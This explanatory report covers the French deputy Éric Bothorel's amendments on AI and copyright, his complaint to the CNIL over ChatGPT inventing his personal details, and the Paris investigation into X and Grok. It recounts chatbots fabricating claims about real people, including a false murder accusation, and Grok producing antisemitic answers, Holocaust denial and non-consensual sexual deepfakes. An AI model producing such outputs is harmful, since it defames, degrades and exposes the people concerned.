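Bothorel's other plenary amendment, number 12, again proposed to delete the bill's only article. He summed up the article in four points: the law would treat all works as copied unless the provider proved otherwise; this would apply to the past, present and future; creators could no longer object to the use of their work; and they would have to take AI companies to court and hope to win. He admitted in the same text that this summary was "somewhat caricatural".

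The first point leaves out a condition. Under the bill, the presumption applies only if somebody brings a civil case about a particular work and produces a clue that makes its use plausible. A lenient judge could accept very thin evidence, though, and popular authors might then benefit from the presumption almost automatically. The remark about the past is also partly right, given the bill's effect on pending cases.

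The third point is wrong. The bill leaves the opt-out as it is, and Bothorel acknowledged this the same day in his explanation of amendment 24, writing that the bill in no way changed the rules on data mining. Creators already have to go to court if a company refuses to pay. He may still be right that most of them would wait years for any money.

He preferred a system of collective licensing, which he called a "SACEM of data" after the society that collects royalties for French songwriters. Each time an AI generated something, a fraction of the value would go to the thousands of creators from whose works the model had learned the relevant style or syntax. He saw the beginnings of this system in the agreements between AI companies and press groups, and in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

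The idea is attractive, but neither of his plenary amendments would have put it into effect. To share out the money fairly, a collecting society would need to know which works a company had used, and tracing one answer back to thousands of texts is harder still. His example of the *New York Times* also supports his opponents' case, since they wanted to make lawsuits a more credible threat so that companies would agree to pay.

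In the meantime, Bothorel recommended that publishers use robots.txt systematically, extend it to state which uses they allow, and check their visitor logs for crawlers that ignore it. For the longer term, he relied on the EU. The European Parliament had adopted a report by the German member Axel Voss on copyright and generative AI in March 2026, and Bothorel wrote that the Commission had promised to turn it into rules without delay. The Socialist deputy Dorine Bregman cited the same report in favour of the bill because the report endorses a presumption of use. Maurel expected a revision of EU law to take three to five years, which he thought would be too late for many creators.

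### Delays in the Assembly

The bill was due in the full Assembly on 11 June, a day when the left-wing opposition group GDR set the agenda. The sitting on such a day ends at midnight, and any remaining texts have to wait for another opportunity. Deputies tabled more than a hundred amendments to the bill, most from Macron's party Renaissance, according to Electron Libre. The Assembly did not reach the bill. Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the authors' society Scam accused the former prime minister Gabriel Attal of organising its "abandonment" with the culture minister's approval.

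Sarah Legrain of La France insoumise had made a similar charge in committee, saying that the tech and AI lobby had clearly written Bothorel's amendments to stop the bill. He replied that Elon Musk, whose platform X he had reported to the Paris prosecutor, would hardly consider him a great friend of tech. He added that "lobbyist" was not a dirty word and that everyone chooses which lobby to listen to. He openly credited the telecoms federation, which confirms that industry helped with AC1 but does not show who wrote the other amendments.

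At least two of the hundred or so amendments for 11 June were Bothorel's, numbers 12 and 24, and one of them would have ended the bill outright. Other deputies also wanted to move the question to Brussels. *Amendement n° 110* (Midy, 2026) would have required the government to seek a revision of the copyright directive within six months of the law's adoption.

The Socialist group put the bill on the agenda for its reserved day, 19 November. The day before the sitting, the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment, according to Burnod. This meant giving up the quick route Maurel had wanted, because any change to the text would send it back to the Senate. The Rassemblement National, which had opposed the bill since June as a threat to French industry, then tabled a series of changes to the amendments. Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, described this as a new attempt to slow the bill, after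 an earlier one by Bothorel's group.

The deputies ran out of time again on 19 November and did not vote, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported the next day. So the Assembly has not decided on Bothorel's amendments 12 and 24 either.

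## The complaints against ChatGPT, X and Grok

Bothorel based his complaints about ChatGPT, X and Grok on laws already in force and did not need a majority in the Assembly. His copyright amendments, by contrast, would have created new rules for AI companies.

### The complaint about ChatGPT

In April 2023, Bothorel complained to the CNIL about ChatGPT. The chatbot had invented details of his life, including his date of birth and job history, according to an AFP report carried by Nordot. The relevant GDPR provisions are Article 5, on accuracy, and Article 16, on correction.

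The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that two people had complained before Bothorel. Zoé Vilain, a lawyer, said that OpenAI had not asked her to accept any terms of use or privacy policy when she signed up. David Libeau, a developer, had asked ChatGPT about himself and received made-up stories about websites and online events.

On 31 March the Italian data protection authority had temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because some of ChatGPT's information about people was wrong. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that the CNIL opened a review procedure on 13 April on five complaints, including Bothorel's. The same day, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted France to regulate ChatGPT rather than block it.

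The CNIL said its investigation might take "a few weeks or several months", according to a CISO2CISO article. More than three years later, no outcome of Bothorel's complaint appears to be public. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, and the Irish authority's leading role may have complicated the CNIL's work.

Italy got results much faster. By 28 April 2023 OpenAI had introduced a way for people to object to the use of their data and to have false information deleted. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it could not correct data inside the model, as the CNIL expert Félicien Vallet said in a talk that June (Vallet (2023), in *IA génératives*).

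### Why one false fact is hard to correct

Training a language model adjusts billions of parameters so that the model becomes better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of texts. The model has no single field for Bothorel's date of birth that an employee could replace, as an ordinary database would. When a user asks when he was born, the model produces a likely continuation of the question. It will probably give the right date if the training texts repeat it often enough, but for a deputy whom few texts mention, it may produce a date that only looks plausible.

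OpenAI could train the model further on the correct date. But the parameters this changes also affect many other answers, so the correction may fail when a user words the question differently, or it may damage answers about other people. Training a new model from scratch costs far more and does not guarantee the right date either.

A chatbot's answers are easier to change. A filter can detect a person's name and block a reply, and a chatbot can look up the date on the web before it answers. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) quotes OpenAI's policy, which lets people request a correction but warns that the company may be unable to make it. In that case, they can ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. Removal may suit a private citizen, but a deputy would have to choose between a chatbot that gets his career wrong and one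 that cannot discuss him.

In *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*, Libeau called for a tool to search the training data, another to edit the model, and limits on what it generates about people. He argued that if AI is too opaque for this, its developers did not design it with privacy in mind.

### Does a false answer breach the GDPR?

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a similar complaint in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI had refused to correct or erase it, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI said it could stop the error only by blocking all information about him. noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate and fine OpenAI, and argued that nobody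 should use a system to generate information about people if it cannot do so accurately.

Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* dismissed the complaint as "laughably silly". It compared ChatGPT to a friend who guesses somebody's birthday, and argued that OpenAI has nothing to correct because ChatGPT keeps no record of the date. Techdirt conceded that the complaint would make more sense against a chatbot that retrieves information from a database. Chatbots now often search the web, so this concession applies to many more answers than it did in 2024.

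In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training turns texts into numbers that capture general patterns. On this view, nobody can demand a correction to the model itself. But an answer about a named person does contain personal data, so the company must respect that person's rights when its chatbot produces one.

Critics replied that if a model outputs personal information, that information must be stored in it. The Munich court's later finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics supports them, at least for texts that a model can reproduce. The finding is less relevant to Bothorel's complaint, because a model can invent a false date of birth without having stored it. According to Christakis, the CNIL seems to prefer to assess what models contain case by case.

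The ICO, the British regulator, would set the standard of accuracy by a system's purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent plots could make things up about real people, but one that summarises customer complaints would have to be accurate. ChatGPT is hard to classify because people use it for both kinds of work. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the European task force concluded in 2024 that such warnings do not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

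Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, fears that fining companies every time a chatbot gets a celebrity's birthday wrong would hold back useful technology in Europe. The GDPR only requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so OpenAI could comply even though ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes. Its case is much weaker if someone reports a particular falsehood and the company leaves it in place, as Schrems said it did.

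The harm can be far more serious than in Bothorel's case. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. But it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. A neighbour who recognised these details might well have believed the murder story.

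### The referral on X's algorithm

In January 2025 Bothorel wrote to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office about X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022. He complained that the range of opinions on X had narrowed under Musk, that the platform did not explain changes to its algorithm and moderation, and that Musk intervened personally in its management. He considered this a threat to democracy. X's recommendation algorithm chooses which posts to show each user, so a hidden change can show a political message to more or fewer people without deleting any posts.

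The prosecutor's office received Bothorel's referral on 12 January, along with one from a senior official at a French public institution. The official had reportedly noticed a surge of racist and homophobic political content. Both suspected that someone was using the algorithm for foreign interference, according to Parquet de Paris (2025), the prosecutor's statement of 11 July.

Bothorel's letter helped to start the inquiry that prosecutors opened that January. They also carried out their own checks and received contributions from French researchers and information from public institutions. On 9 July they assigned the investigation to the gendarmerie.

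In July the prosecutor named two offences, both allegedly committed as an organised group: distorting the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. The first corresponds to Bothorel's complaint about the algorithm. The prosecutor did not explain what data X had allegedly extracted.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

France has no specific offence of biasing a recommendation algorithm. The offence of distorting a data-processing system comes from a 1988 law aimed mainly at hackers. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison if an organised group commits it.

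Prosecutors would have to prove that someone deliberately made X's system work differently from how it should. This is easy to see when a hacker alters a bank's software. But X decides how its own algorithm works, so a court would need some standard for judging whether the result was distorted. The platform's own explanations could provide one. If X told users that it ranked posts by their interests while its engineers secretly boosted one party, the prosecution would have a reasonable argument. It would be much harder to convict X for a preference it had openly announced.

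Statistics alone are unlikely to settle the matter. Researchers might find that X shows its users more far-right posts than before, but the users' own clicks could also cause this. Investigators would need the code, records of changes to it or internal messages that explain the purpose. To prove that an organised group was involved, they would also have to show that several people had planned the offence together.

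The offence does not require foreign interference, so prosecutors could obtain a conviction without proving Bothorel's main suspicion. Proof that a foreign government had benefited from the algorithm would not be enough unless someone had deliberately distorted the system.

### From X to Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, produced antisemitic answers, some praising Hitler. Bothorel publicly criticised it that month. In November Grok claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used to disinfect against typhus, a familiar argument of Holocaust deniers. Several ministers reported this to the prosecutor, and the Human Rights League and SOS Racisme filed complaints. Prosecutors then added Holocaust denial to the inquiry into X.

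On 2 January 2026 Bothorel and the Socialist deputy Arthur Delaporte contacted the prosecutor about sexual deepfakes. Grok had generated thousands and posted them on X without the consent of the people shown, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Ministers reported sexual content from Grok the same day. The prosecutor's office added the matter to the existing investigation and cited the SREN law's basic penalty for sexual deepfakes.

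The deepfakes raise a different problem from the algorithm. The offence fits the facts closely, but a court would have to decide who committed it. Users asked for the images, while Grok made and posted them. X can argue that the users are responsible. OpenAI made that argument unsuccessfully in a Munich case over song lyrics, but a French court would have to establish the companies' responsibility under French criminal law.

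#### The search and the missed hearing

On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices, with Europol present. Parquet de Paris (2026), the statement issued that day, listed seven offences, which now included running an illegal online platform and complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors. The prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, described her approach as constructive and said the aim was to make X comply with French law.

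She summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called employees as witnesses that week. The interviews were meant to let the two executives give their side and propose ways to comply, but neither appeared. The prosecutor's office told AFP that their absence would not stop the investigation, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*.

In a question to the government on 5 May, Bothorel praised the prosecutors for their persistence in summoning Musk, whereas the European Commission, he said, "trembles" at the thought of American tariffs. This was unfair to the Commission, which had already fined X the equivalent of about $140 million, by Noude's figure, although not for its recommendation algorithm. The argument was also unusual for a deputy who generally prefers European rules to national ones. But the DSA does not replace national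 criminal law, so the French case can continue alongside the Commission's work.

#### The request to the investigating judges

The next day the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The announcement of 7 May (Parquet de Paris, 2026) listed nine offences. The new ones included unlawfully collecting personal data, failing to keep it secure and violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence.

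Beccuau asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings Corp, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. The judges can do so only if they find serious or consistent evidence that a person may have taken part in an offence. Formal investigation is not a conviction, and the judges may still drop the case. If the suspects do not answer a summons, a warrant can have the same effect as formal investigation. Being under formal investigation would let the suspects see the case file and ask for a second expert opinion.

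Of the nine offences, Bothorel's referrals concern only distorting the algorithm and distributing sexual deepfakes. Others reported the Holocaust denial. The prosecutor has not said who first raised the images of minors, the handling of personal data or the secrecy of correspondence, so the whole case should not be attributed to Bothorel.

In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September. Earlier that month Godard (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* that magistrates might challenge X's status as a host. The law protects hosts from liability for users' posts if they play no active part in selecting or approving them. Without this protection X would face much greater risks, possibly including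 a block in France. No court has yet ruled on the allegations against X, Grok or Musk.

### The objections to the case

X calls the case political. In July 2025 it denied manipulating its algorithm and called Bothorel's accusation false. It refused to give investigators access to the algorithm and to real-time data on posts. It also objected to David Chavalarias, a researcher it expected to examine the data, because he had led a campaign to help people leave X. After the search in February 2026, it again called the case political.

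Beccuau says she opened the case because of referrals and wants to protect victims and make platforms respect French law. Bothorel belongs to the president's camp, but he could not order an investigation, and French law forbids ministers to give prosecutors instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges are even more independent than prosecutors, so their involvement since May makes X's objection less convincing. Brousse's book strengthens the objection, because X has better grounds to question a prosecutor's impartiality when she argues publicly for action against a suspect before the judges have decided.

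X's complaint about Chavalarias is worth taking seriously, because a study's result can depend on which accounts and posts the researcher selects. It is a reason to appoint another expert or let X challenge the method, but not to withhold the evidence altogether.

The American authorities have refused to cooperate with the investigation. This makes evidence harder to get, because the people who know how X's algorithm works and the records of changes to it are probably in the United States, where French judges cannot send police. The prosecutor has chosen to continue without Musk and to ask for warrants if necessary. That may be enough for the charges about Grok, because its posts were public. It is less likely to be enough for the charges about the algorithm, because the prosecution has to show what X's managers intended.

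On 17 March the French prosecutor Brousse sent two reports to American authorities, one of them to the stock market regulator, the SEC, about possible market manipulation, according to Noude. The reports did not require the Americans to act.

X also says that the investigation threatens free speech. Beccuau answers that a platform operating in France must obey French law. France has punished Holocaust denial since 1990, while the American constitution largely protects it, so the two countries' laws treat Grok's answers on Auschwitz differently. Their laws are closer on sexual deepfakes, because publishing them without consent has also been a federal crime in the United States since 2025.

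The free-speech objection is strongest against the part of the case that began with Bothorel's first referral. Choosing which posts to promote is like choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, and a government could abuse a law that punished platforms for their political slant. French judges could limit this danger by requiring proof of secret manipulation that contradicts what X tells its users. X would still be free to favour opinions openly, including those Bothorel considers dangerous.
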